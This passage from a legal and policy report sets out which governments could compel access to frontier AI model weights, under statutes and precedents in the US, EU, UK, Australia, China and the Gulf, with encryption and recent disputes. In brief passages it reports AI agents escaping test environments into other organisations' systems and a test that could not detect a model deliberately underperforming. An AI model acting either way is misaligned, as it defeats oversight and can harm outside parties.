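Subpoenas need less approval. A prosecutor working with a grand jury can demand files without asking a judge first, and many agencies can issue their own subpoenas. The company can challenge the demand in court before it hands anything over, either by asking a judge to quash a grand jury subpoena or by declining an agency's subpoena and making the agency sue, which often takes months. Courts mainly consider whether the material is relevant and the demand reasonable. Trade secrets are not exempt, but judges commonly limit how others may see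 them. In software lawsuits, for example, experts often inspect source code on an isolated computer. A developer that offered the same arrangement for its weights would have a fair chance of reducing a level 4 demand to level 3.

### The All Writs Act and Apple

If agents seize a file they cannot read, they may ask a court to order someone to help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" in support of cases already before them. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to require a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much the order would burden it, and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

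The best-known dispute under the act began on 16 February 2016, when a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Apple would have had to write software that removed the phone's limits on guessing its passcode. It refused and asked the judge to withdraw the order. The day before the hearing, the Justice Department said an outside party might be able to open the phone, and a week later it dropped the request before any higher court had ruled. In a separate drug case in New York, a magistrate judge had already refused a similar request because the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer", as quoted by Rozenshtein.

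In a March 2016 brief in the California case, the Justice Department said that if Apple preferred not to write the software, the government could seek Apple's source code and private signing key so that its own engineers could do the work. This bears directly on weights because it would have been a demand for a technology company's most closely guarded files. The government never pursued that demand.

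Rozenshtein uses the Apple litigation to warn that courts may be reluctant to force a company to build something at odds with its own product, even under a stronger statute such as the DPA. The warning applies less to an order to copy weights, because Apple could show that engineers would have to create and test new software, whereas a developer that already holds its weights could copy them with little work. The developer's better argument is that the All Writs Act only supplements other powers, so a court can use it only to support a warrant or some other proceeding. The act can therefore help investigators decrypt a file they may lawfully have, but it gives a defence ministry no independent claim to one.

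### Lavabit and orders for secret keys

The Justice Department's brief cited the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. On 28 June 2013 a court ordered the company to help the FBI collect data on the messages of one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked National Security Agency files that month. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted. The government then obtained a subpoena and a warrant for its private encryption keys. These would have exposed the traffic of about 400,000 users, but the government promised to look only at the one account.

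On 2 August Levison handed over the keys as 11 pages of nearly illegible four-point type. The court then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable version. He gave in after two days, less than six weeks after the first order, and closed the service on 8 August. A federal appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014. It did not decide whether the law allowed a demand for the keys, because Levison had not raised his main objections in the lower court.

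Lavabit is evidence that a judge may allow a very broad intrusion if the government promises to use only a narrow part of what it obtains. It also shows how quickly a home state might obtain the key to weights that a developer stores encrypted with a host. The case is weaker evidence of how a large developer would fare, because Levison began without a lawyer and a frontier developer could have several in court the same day.

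### National security demands

The most frequently used national security powers concern people's communications. A senior FBI official can use a national security letter to obtain a customer's basic subscriber and billing records without a judge's approval. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government require providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, under procedures that a special court reviews each year. Congress renewed section 702 for two years in April 2024, so a rater should check its status on the date of the rating.

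These powers might reveal who used a developer's chatbot or, under section 702, what a foreign user typed. They do not provide information about the model, so they do not reach even level 1. FISA also allows secret physical searches if a judge of the special court finds probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such an order could cover a stolen copy of the weights on a suspected spy's laptop, but it would be an odd way to search the developer's own servers. A company can challenge a section 702 directive in the special court, but the proceedings are secret and the company usually cannot tell its customers about them.

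### Emergency economic powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He needs no one else's approval. He can also require records about such dealings, which is level 1 when they concern a model. But blocking property only freezes it, and freezing a file does not give the government a copy.

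The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) permits confiscation only when the country is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack. CBS News reports that Congress was arguing in November 2026 over money for a war with Iran, so a president could probably show that the country was in hostilities. An American developer's weights would still not be foreign property. A foreign shareholder might give the government an argument for blocking the weights, but not for confiscating them.

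Courts have sometimes blocked IEEPA measures quickly. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington suspended a ban on new downloads of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, hours before it took effect. The Supreme Court also struck down tariffs that rested on IEEPA, which suggests that the justices will not interpret its verbs broadly.

Export controls, the power behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic, restrict who else may receive a model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences and demand records, but it does not give the department a right to a copy of the model. However, because the department can stop a company from serving foreign customers, it could make a licence conditional on test access at level 2 or inspection at level 3, and the company might accept within hours. The act exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency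 action, so a developer would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the act. This makes quick relief less likely.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the commissioner of patents, usually at the request of a defence agency, order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. Defence agencies can read the applications, which may give them level 1 information about a training method. But an applicant has to explain how an invention works, which seldom requires filing a trained model's weights, and the act does not cover a developer that never applies for a patent.

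### What the president cannot do alone

In April 1952, with a steel strike approaching during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as president and named no statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had no such power.

Lawyers still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*. A president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman's case was in the weakest category because Congress had considered a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and declined to grant it. An order for weights that rested on presidential authority alone would face a similar objection, because Congress let the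 DPA's requisition power expire the year after *Youngstown*. The government would therefore try hard to fit its demand under Title I of the DPA, which is still in force, so that the president would be acting with Congress's authorisation.

The Court also mentioned two statutes that did allow seizures, Title II of the DPA and section 18 of the Selective Service Act, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. Section 18, which is still in force at 50 U.S.C. 3816, lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces and, if a company refuses, take possession of its plant and run it. This is the clearest statutory route to level 5, and a lapse of the DPA would not affect it. It is an open question whether a weights file counts as an "article" and a data centre as a "plant".

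*Youngstown* also suggests how long courts may take in a crisis. A district court ruled against Truman after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the next day. The mills remained under nominal government control until the Supreme Court decided the case on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Nothing irreversible happened in the meantime because the companies' own managers kept running the mills, but a government with access to a developer's servers could copy the weights on the first day.

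### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, which can include trade secrets as well as land, machines and shares. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can qualify in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over data that a pesticide maker had submitted to a regulator. It also held that the company could not block the use of its data for lack of payment as long as it could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer whose only complaint was lack of payment would probably have to hand over the weights first and claim the money later. Similarly, 28 U.S.C. 1498 limits owners to a claim for money when the government uses patented inventions or copyrighted works without permission.

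The government might owe little for a copy of the weights. Compensation is generally based on the owner's loss, and if the government keeps its copy secret, the developer can go on selling access to everyone else. It might lose little more than the government's own business. If the copy leaked, the loss could approach the model's whole commercial value. Even then, the expense might not restrain the officials who give the order, because the Treasury pays most such judgments from a standing fund rather than from the department's budget. The duty to pay is therefore a weak reason to lower an estimate at level 4. It is a stronger reason at level 5, where a court might have to value a company, although even that amount may be uncertain, given Porcaro's argument about the two controlling shares.

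### The powers by level

The table rates the legal support for using each power to demand each of the five levels of access to an American developer's weights. "Settled" means clear law or long practice supports the demand. "Arguable" means the text or a close precedent supports it but a serious objection remains. "Untested" means no court is known to have ruled on anything close. A dash means the power does not plausibly reach that level. The marks are judgements about the law at the end of November 2026 and assume the DPA is in force.

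| Power | Who approves | Level 1: information | Level 2: use | Level 3: inspection | Level 4: copy | Level 5: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | President or a department | – | Settled on normal terms | Untested | Untested | – |
| DPA compelled contracts and allocation | President or a department | – | Arguable | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| DPA Title VII | President or a department | Settled | – | Untested | – | – |
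| Selective Service Act, section 18 | President | – | – | – | Untested | Untested |
| Search warrant | Judge | Settled | – | Settled, for evidence | Settled, for evidence | – |
| Subpoena | Prosecutor or agency | Settled | – | Arguable | Arguable | – |
| All Writs Act or key order supporting a warrant | Judge | – | – | – | Arguable | – |
| FISA physical search | FISA court judge | – | – | – | Untested | – |
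| IEEPA | President | Settled, for foreign-linked dealings | – | – | – | – |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Settled | Untested, as a licence condition | Untested, as a licence condition | – | – |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Commissioner of patents | Settled, for patent applications | – | – | – | – |

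## Which other states could reach the weights, and where copies are kept

A state other than the developer's own could reach the weights if it has authority over the company or its staff, or if it controls a machine that holds a copy.

A state can give orders to any company that has a subsidiary, employees or customers on its territory, even if no copy of the weights is kept there, and can back those orders with fines, a sales ban or arrests. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced messages that a judge wanted in a drug case. Another judge freed him the next day. A developer's local sales manager could be arrested in the same way without ever having had access to the weights. A state has more leverage where the staff do have access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London,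 so British authorities could give orders to people who work on the models every day, wherever Google stores the files.

A state may not need the developer's help to obtain weights stored on servers it controls. The data centre's operator can hand over the weights under a warrant, or police can seize the servers, though the copy on them may be encrypted.

### An inventory of copies

To find out which states have either kind of hold, a rater lists every copy of the weights. The best place to start is wherever the model answers queries, because the chips there need the weights in memory. Cloud companies publish lists of the models they offer in each region, but these are only a rough guide. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, can forward a query to another region, so a model listed for one region may have no copy there. The developer's own deployment records are better evidence.

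The rater next lists the training clusters, which also store checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The rater then adds backups, copies on customers' own servers and on classified government networks, and anything lent to outside testers. The inventory below is for an invented developer whose home state is A.

| Copy | Holder | Host state | Holder of the decryption keys | States that could obtain readable weights |
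|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster and checkpoints | Developer | A | Developer, in A | A |
| Cloud region abroad | Cloud company's local subsidiary | B | Developer, in A | A; B only if it also gets the key |
| Customer's own servers | A bank | C | The bank, in C | C |
| Classified network | Defence ministry of A | A | The ministry | A, which already has them |
| Off-site backup | Storage company | D | Developer, in A, with a spare key at a law firm in E | A; D and E only if they cooperate |

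State E has no copy of the weights and no developer office, so a rater who listed only data centres would have missed it. State A already has level 4 access through the classified network if the ministry can copy the file without help. That access isn't compelled if the developer agreed to it freely.

Each line of the inventory should also record the form of the copy. Developers often split a large model across several machines, so one seized server may contain only a fraction of it. They also make compressed versions that store each number less precisely, which take up less space but lose little capability. The inventory needs a date because developers add and remove copies when they open or close a region.

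Most copies of American models are probably in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that two countries control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. But the rating has to include any state that hosts even one copy, and small risks add up across states as they do across years. If five host states each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of obtaining readable weights, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5 per cent.

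### The EU's powers to ask and to evaluate

Although the European Union is not a state, a rater can treat it as one because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models across all 27 members. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's provision on scope, which covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Commission would therefore have authority over a developer that placed a model on that market, even if the developer kept every copy of the weights in Texas.

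Article 91 is the milder power and rates level 1. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission may request the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, evaluate the model itself. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 92*), the office can do this if the information from Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, meaning serious risks at the scale of the whole EU. The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the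 evaluation.

Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, allows the access requested to extend to the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. This clearly supports level 3, although the Act itself does not mention weights at this point.

Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft of this list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He argued that some dangers do not show up in answers to queries. As an example, he cited a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR warned that its method could not reliably detect a model underperforming on purpose.

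It is unclear whether the Commission could demand a copy of the weights (level 4). It may be able to, because the list of types of access is not exhaustive and some employees can presumably copy the file. The Commission also wants to test models in its own facilities. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Testing a model there would require either a copy or a remote connection. However, the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and inspection on the developer's premises would serve most purposes. The regulation also has no rule on how the Commission would store or delete a copy of the weights, although it provides for companies to submit source code.

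The line between levels 3 and 4 is also harder to see because the Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Uuk supported this because a company that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. But a developer would also need logs to notice that somebody had copied the file. Inspectors with employee-level access and no logging might be able to make a copy without the developer's help, in which case a rater should treat the arrangement as level 4.

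A developer could challenge an access decision in the EU's General Court. It would probably argue that implementing rules may only carry out the parent law, and that the Commission exceeded Article 92 by including weights in those rules. The Commission would reply that "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover weights. A lawsuit does not suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension. However, Articles 91 and 92 do not allow officials to enter a building and take the file. If the developer refuses access, the main penalty is a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion would face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which it might prefer to pay rather than hand over the weights.

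### How the Commission has used these powers

Before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission relied on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, while Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it.

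The European Commission's investigatory powers under the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first binding requests for information to 29 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports somewhat different numbers, with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, putting the safety group at about 10 companies and the copyright group at about 20. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

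On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as required, but that her officials had learned of some from the press.

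Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to these cases, partly because it exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal testing.

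All the known demands are therefore at level 1, and the Commission has not publicly used Article 92. But four months is a short record for a new power. The Commission can move to Article 92 on two grounds, one of which is unsatisfactory answers under Article 91. A rater might reasonably rate the risk of level 3 well above that of level 4 for the EU, and revise both ratings if the Commission announces an evaluation.

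The AI Act leaves national security to the member states. A copy of the weights in Frankfurt therefore needs a separate entry for Germany, whose police and intelligence services have their own powers.

### The UK and the Apple case

The UK's best-known power over technology companies is the technical capability notice, under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help when an agency later obtains a warrant or similar authorisation. The home secretary issues it, a senior judge acting as a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

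Apple received such a notice in early 2025 about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud files on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even under a valid order. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, explains that the British government used the notice to demand that Apple retain the ability to read them. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025.

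The first demand also covered users in the United States. Singh reports in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that Britain dropped it after Washington objected, then issued a second notice limited to users in Britain. Apple challenged that notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

The government refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges confirmed that Apple had received one. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the judges found only that the government had not shown that confirmation would damage national security. The notice's content remains unpublished. The judges have not yet heard arguments on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming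 for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

The Apple case matters to any developer that plans to protect weights by making sure its staff in a host state cannot decrypt them. Apple had removed its own ability to comply, and the government ordered it to keep that ability. A developer might face a similar order if its chatbot made it a telecommunications operator, a term the Act defines very broadly. But the case is not a precedent for a demand for weights, because the government wanted customers' files and not Apple's own. A notice also gives the state no data until an agency has a warrant. The American objections suggest that a home state may defend its companies against a host, at least when its own citizens are affected.

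An equipment interference warrant is the more direct route to a copy on a machine in Britain. Section 99 of the same Act lets an agency interfere with equipment to obtain communications or "any other information", which includes a weights file. A secretary of state issues warrants for the intelligence services, again with a judicial commissioner's approval, and each must be necessary for a purpose such as national security or preventing serious crime. Telecommunications operators must take reasonably practicable steps to help. In a serious emergency, ministers can also make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to requisition or confiscate property. Nobody is known to have used either power for a model.

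### Australia's assistance law

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 created three ways to seek a technology company's help. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels the company to do something it can already do, and a technical capability notice compels it to build a new ability. Both the attorney-general and the communications minister must approve a technical capability notice. The law applies to almost anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia, which would include a foreign chatbot company.

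The help can include "technical information", and the government's explanatory memorandum for the bill gave source code as an example. An agency could therefore obtain level 1 information about a model fairly easily. It might argue that weights are technical information too, which would take it to level 4. The developer would have two good replies. The demand must be reasonable and proportionate to a purpose such as investigating serious crime or safeguarding national security, and a notice cannot replace a warrant where the law requires one.

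The Act's best-known safeguard, a ban on forcing companies to build a "systemic weakness" into their products, would help less, because copying a file doesn't weaken the product other customers use. Police and the domestic intelligence service can also seek computer access warrants, which allow them to copy data from a machine in Australia.

### China and the dispute over its laws

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The more specific Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which covers weights. Under Article 35, companies must cooperate when the police or state security services need data for national security or a criminal investigation.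 The agency must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law doesn't require a court order. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000.

Lawyers disagree about how much these laws can force companies to do. In 2018 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei gave US regulators a legal opinion in which Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make manufacturers plant back doors in their equipment, and that the duty to assist had legal limits. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that these legal limits mattered little in practice. In his view, a company that received a demand from the security services would have no independent court to protect it and could not realistically refuse.

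If Clarke is right, officials could compel a company with or without Article 7, so its exact wording matters little to the rating. The small fines support this view, because they would hardly deter a large developer if they were the only consequence of refusing. A rater would then treat level 4 as readily available to the Chinese state and concentrate on how often the state would want a copy. Secrecy makes that hard to judge, so confidence in the rating should be low.

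These laws mainly affect Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Several of them publish the weights of their leading models, which the state can download, so the risk concerns the models they have not released. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so American developers are exposed mainly through their employees. Article 7 covers citizens as well as companies, and a Chinese citizen working abroad may have relatives in China.

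### The Gulf states as hosts

The Gulf states now host AI data centers on a large scale. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. G42, an Emirati technology company, was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. The inventory would list the host state and the building's owner separately, but Sheikh Tahnoon could influence both.

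Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a single provision that serves the same role as Article 92 in the EU. Neither country has an elected legislature that can block the ruler, and there are few published rulings on security orders to foreign companies. A rater should therefore start with physical control of the site, which could in practice give the state level 4 access or control of the facility. Foreign law would apply to the computers inside Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies, but Saudi police would still control the road to the building.

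The strongest reason to expect restraint is that both states depend on the United States for advanced chips, and a seizure would put future supplies at risk. The developer's home state might also forbid the transfer. While the US export order of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic could not have given Mythos or Fable to any foreign government without a licence. The Commerce Department lifted those controls on 30 June, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

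### What the CLOUD Act covers

Under 18 U.S.C. 2713, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 extends existing powers such as search warrants to data abroad, but only to data that providers of communications and remote computing services hold for or about their customers. This is narrower than European customers often suggest when they cite the Act as letting the US government reach any data an American company holds.

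A developer's own weights are neither a customer's message nor a record about a customer, so the Act does not cover a copy on the developer's own machines. It may cover a copy held by a cloud company, because the developer is then the customer. However, the underlying statute's protections and disclosure powers apply to files that a provider holds solely for storage or processing. If the cloud company also sells access to the model under its own brand, either side could argue that it holds the weights for another purpose.

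This gap does little to protect an American developer from its own government. US courts have long required companies within their jurisdiction to produce their own documents from abroad. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a grand jury subpoena to the Swiss commodity trader Marc Rich & Co. for records it kept outside the United States. An American developer that moves its only copy of the weights to Norway therefore adds Norway to the states that could reach them, and the United States remains one of those states.

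The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign governments can send orders directly to American providers. The UK and Australia have such agreements. These orders may not target a US person, a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States, so neither country could properly use them to get an American developer's weights from its cloud host.

The table shows the highest level each regime could reach. Where the law is unclear, the table separates what the legal text supports from what a government might argue.

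| Regime | Provision | Who approves | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, Article 91 | Commission | 1 |
| EU | AI Act, Article 92, and Regulation 2026/1755 | Commission | 3; 4 arguable |
| UK | Investigatory Powers Act, section 253 (capability notice) | Home secretary and judicial commissioner | None by itself |
| UK | Investigatory Powers Act, section 99 (equipment interference) | Usually a secretary of state and judicial commissioner | 4, untested for weights |
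| Australia | Assistance and Access Act (compulsory notices) | Agency head or ministers | 1; 4 arguable |
| China | Data Security Law, Article 35 | Security services' own procedure | 4 |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No single provision | The government | 4 or 5 in practice |
| US, for data abroad | CLOUD Act | Judge, for stored files | 4 for a cloud-hosted copy, arguable |

### What encryption changes when a host seizes the hardware

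Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk, but the chips need decrypted weights to run the model. Encryption in use, which manufacturers sell as confidential computing, is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The hardware encrypts the working memory or blocks the machine's owner from accessing it, so the host's administrators cannot read it.

Developers can combine this with remote key custody, in which the decryption key is stored in another country. When a server starts, its chip produces a signed report of the software the server has loaded. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list. If both checks pass, the service sends the key into the protected part of the chip, where the host's staff cannot see it.

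If police unplug the servers and take them away, the memory loses its contents and the disks contain only unreadable data. The police could restart the machines with the approved software and connect them to the key service, because the signed report does not necessarily show where a server is. The developer therefore has to notice the seizure and block those machines. Even if the developer were slow to block them, the approved software would only answer queries, which is level 2. Soldiers who left the servers running and used the model would also have only level 2 access, until the developer cut it off.

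A well-equipped state may be able to defeat the hardware. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD's protected environments, including keys used to sign the reports, and showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's protections. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside what their products are designed to stop. A host state that has seized the building has the physical access these attacks need, so encryption in use should lower the risk estimate for that state, but not to zero.

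As an invented example, if there is a 4 per cent chance that a host state seizes a server and a 10 per cent chance that it can then read the encrypted weights, encryption lowers the chance of level 4 access by this route from 4 to 0.4 per cent. A seized file that stays unreadable counts as an attempt in the track record, and the rater should revisit it if the key leaks.

The home state can still order the developer to release the keys, or to approve software that exports the weights. A host state can threaten the developer's local staff or its other business until head office complies. Some developers may want to split a key between offices in two countries, so that neither office can decrypt the weights alone. This protects against a host state that can reach only one office, but the home state can order the directors to obtain both halves.

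## What governments have demanded of AI developers since 2023

No government is publicly confirmed to have forced a developer to hand over a copy of a frontier model's weights. The known demands have mostly been for information about models (level 1) or for use of them (level 2). Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States, where companies can sue in open court and officials announce threats on social media. A similar demand in China or the United Arab Emirates would be less likely to become public, so the absence of known cases there is weaker evidence that none have occurred.

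### Reporting duties under the 2023 order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold was higher than outside estimates for any model released by then. Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

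The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the DPA to compel such reports. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting schedule that September but never finalised it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot check which companies filed them or how complete they were.

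This was a level 1 order that succeeded at least in part, but companies had little reason to resist it. In July 2023, seven of them had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities and share information about risks with governments. Their compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to a demand for the weights. The question about who possessed the weights is more relevant, because an official who wants a copy must first know where the copies are.

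The US government obtained level 2 access by agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, test major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The companies signed the agreements in August 2024, and there is no public sign that the government threatened them.

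### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented attempt to compel a frontier developer. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account, from a court petition, of how the dispute began. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

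In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by directing that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. He met Dario Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm that Friday to drop its two restrictions, threatening to use the DPA if it did not. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday.

The Pentagon did not carry out the threat. Instead, on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*). Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts. He also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which supply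 its computing power.

The next day OpenAI announced its own contract with the Pentagon for classified work and claimed to have kept similar limits, although Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use". Having another supplier may help explain why the Pentagon dropped the DPA threat, since a state that can buy a comparable model elsewhere has less reason to compel a reluctant developer. A large lead by one company is therefore a reason to raise the risk estimate.

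This was a level 2 demand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, reports that emails released by a court show a dispute over the model's guardrails, not over access to it. The Pentagon already had access to Claude and sought wider use of it, which it did not get. No public account of the dispute describes a demand for the weights.

The ban came with a second demand for level 2 access. Hegseth's designation provided for Anthropic to continue serving the military during a six-month transition, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Endrias and Rozenshtein, US forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. But Amodei had already offered to help with a smooth transition, so the threat may have made no difference.

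### The August and September rulings

Hegseth formalised the exclusion in early March under two statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. This was narrower than the complete boycott Hegseth had announced. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

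On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. That statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Nolan reports that she also found the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he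 also accepted the Pentagon's concern that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

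Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. In the latest step on the public record, the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive a legal challenge. A court in California accepted their argument that the law covers only hostile actors, but a court in Washington rejected it under a differently worded statute. Both writers had expected Hegseth to rely on section 3252, partly because FASCSA normally gives a company 30 days' notice. He avoided that delay by declaring an urgent national security interest. A rater who relies on a legal forecast should allow for the government using another statute.

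If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon has a penalty that it can impose quickly and that a court has upheld, which is a reason to raise the level 2 estimate for developers that depend on defence work, directly or through their customers. It is a weaker reason to raise the level 4 estimate, because Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the product, and a developer that only declines to deliver its weights has not changed how the product behaves.

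### The June 2026 export order

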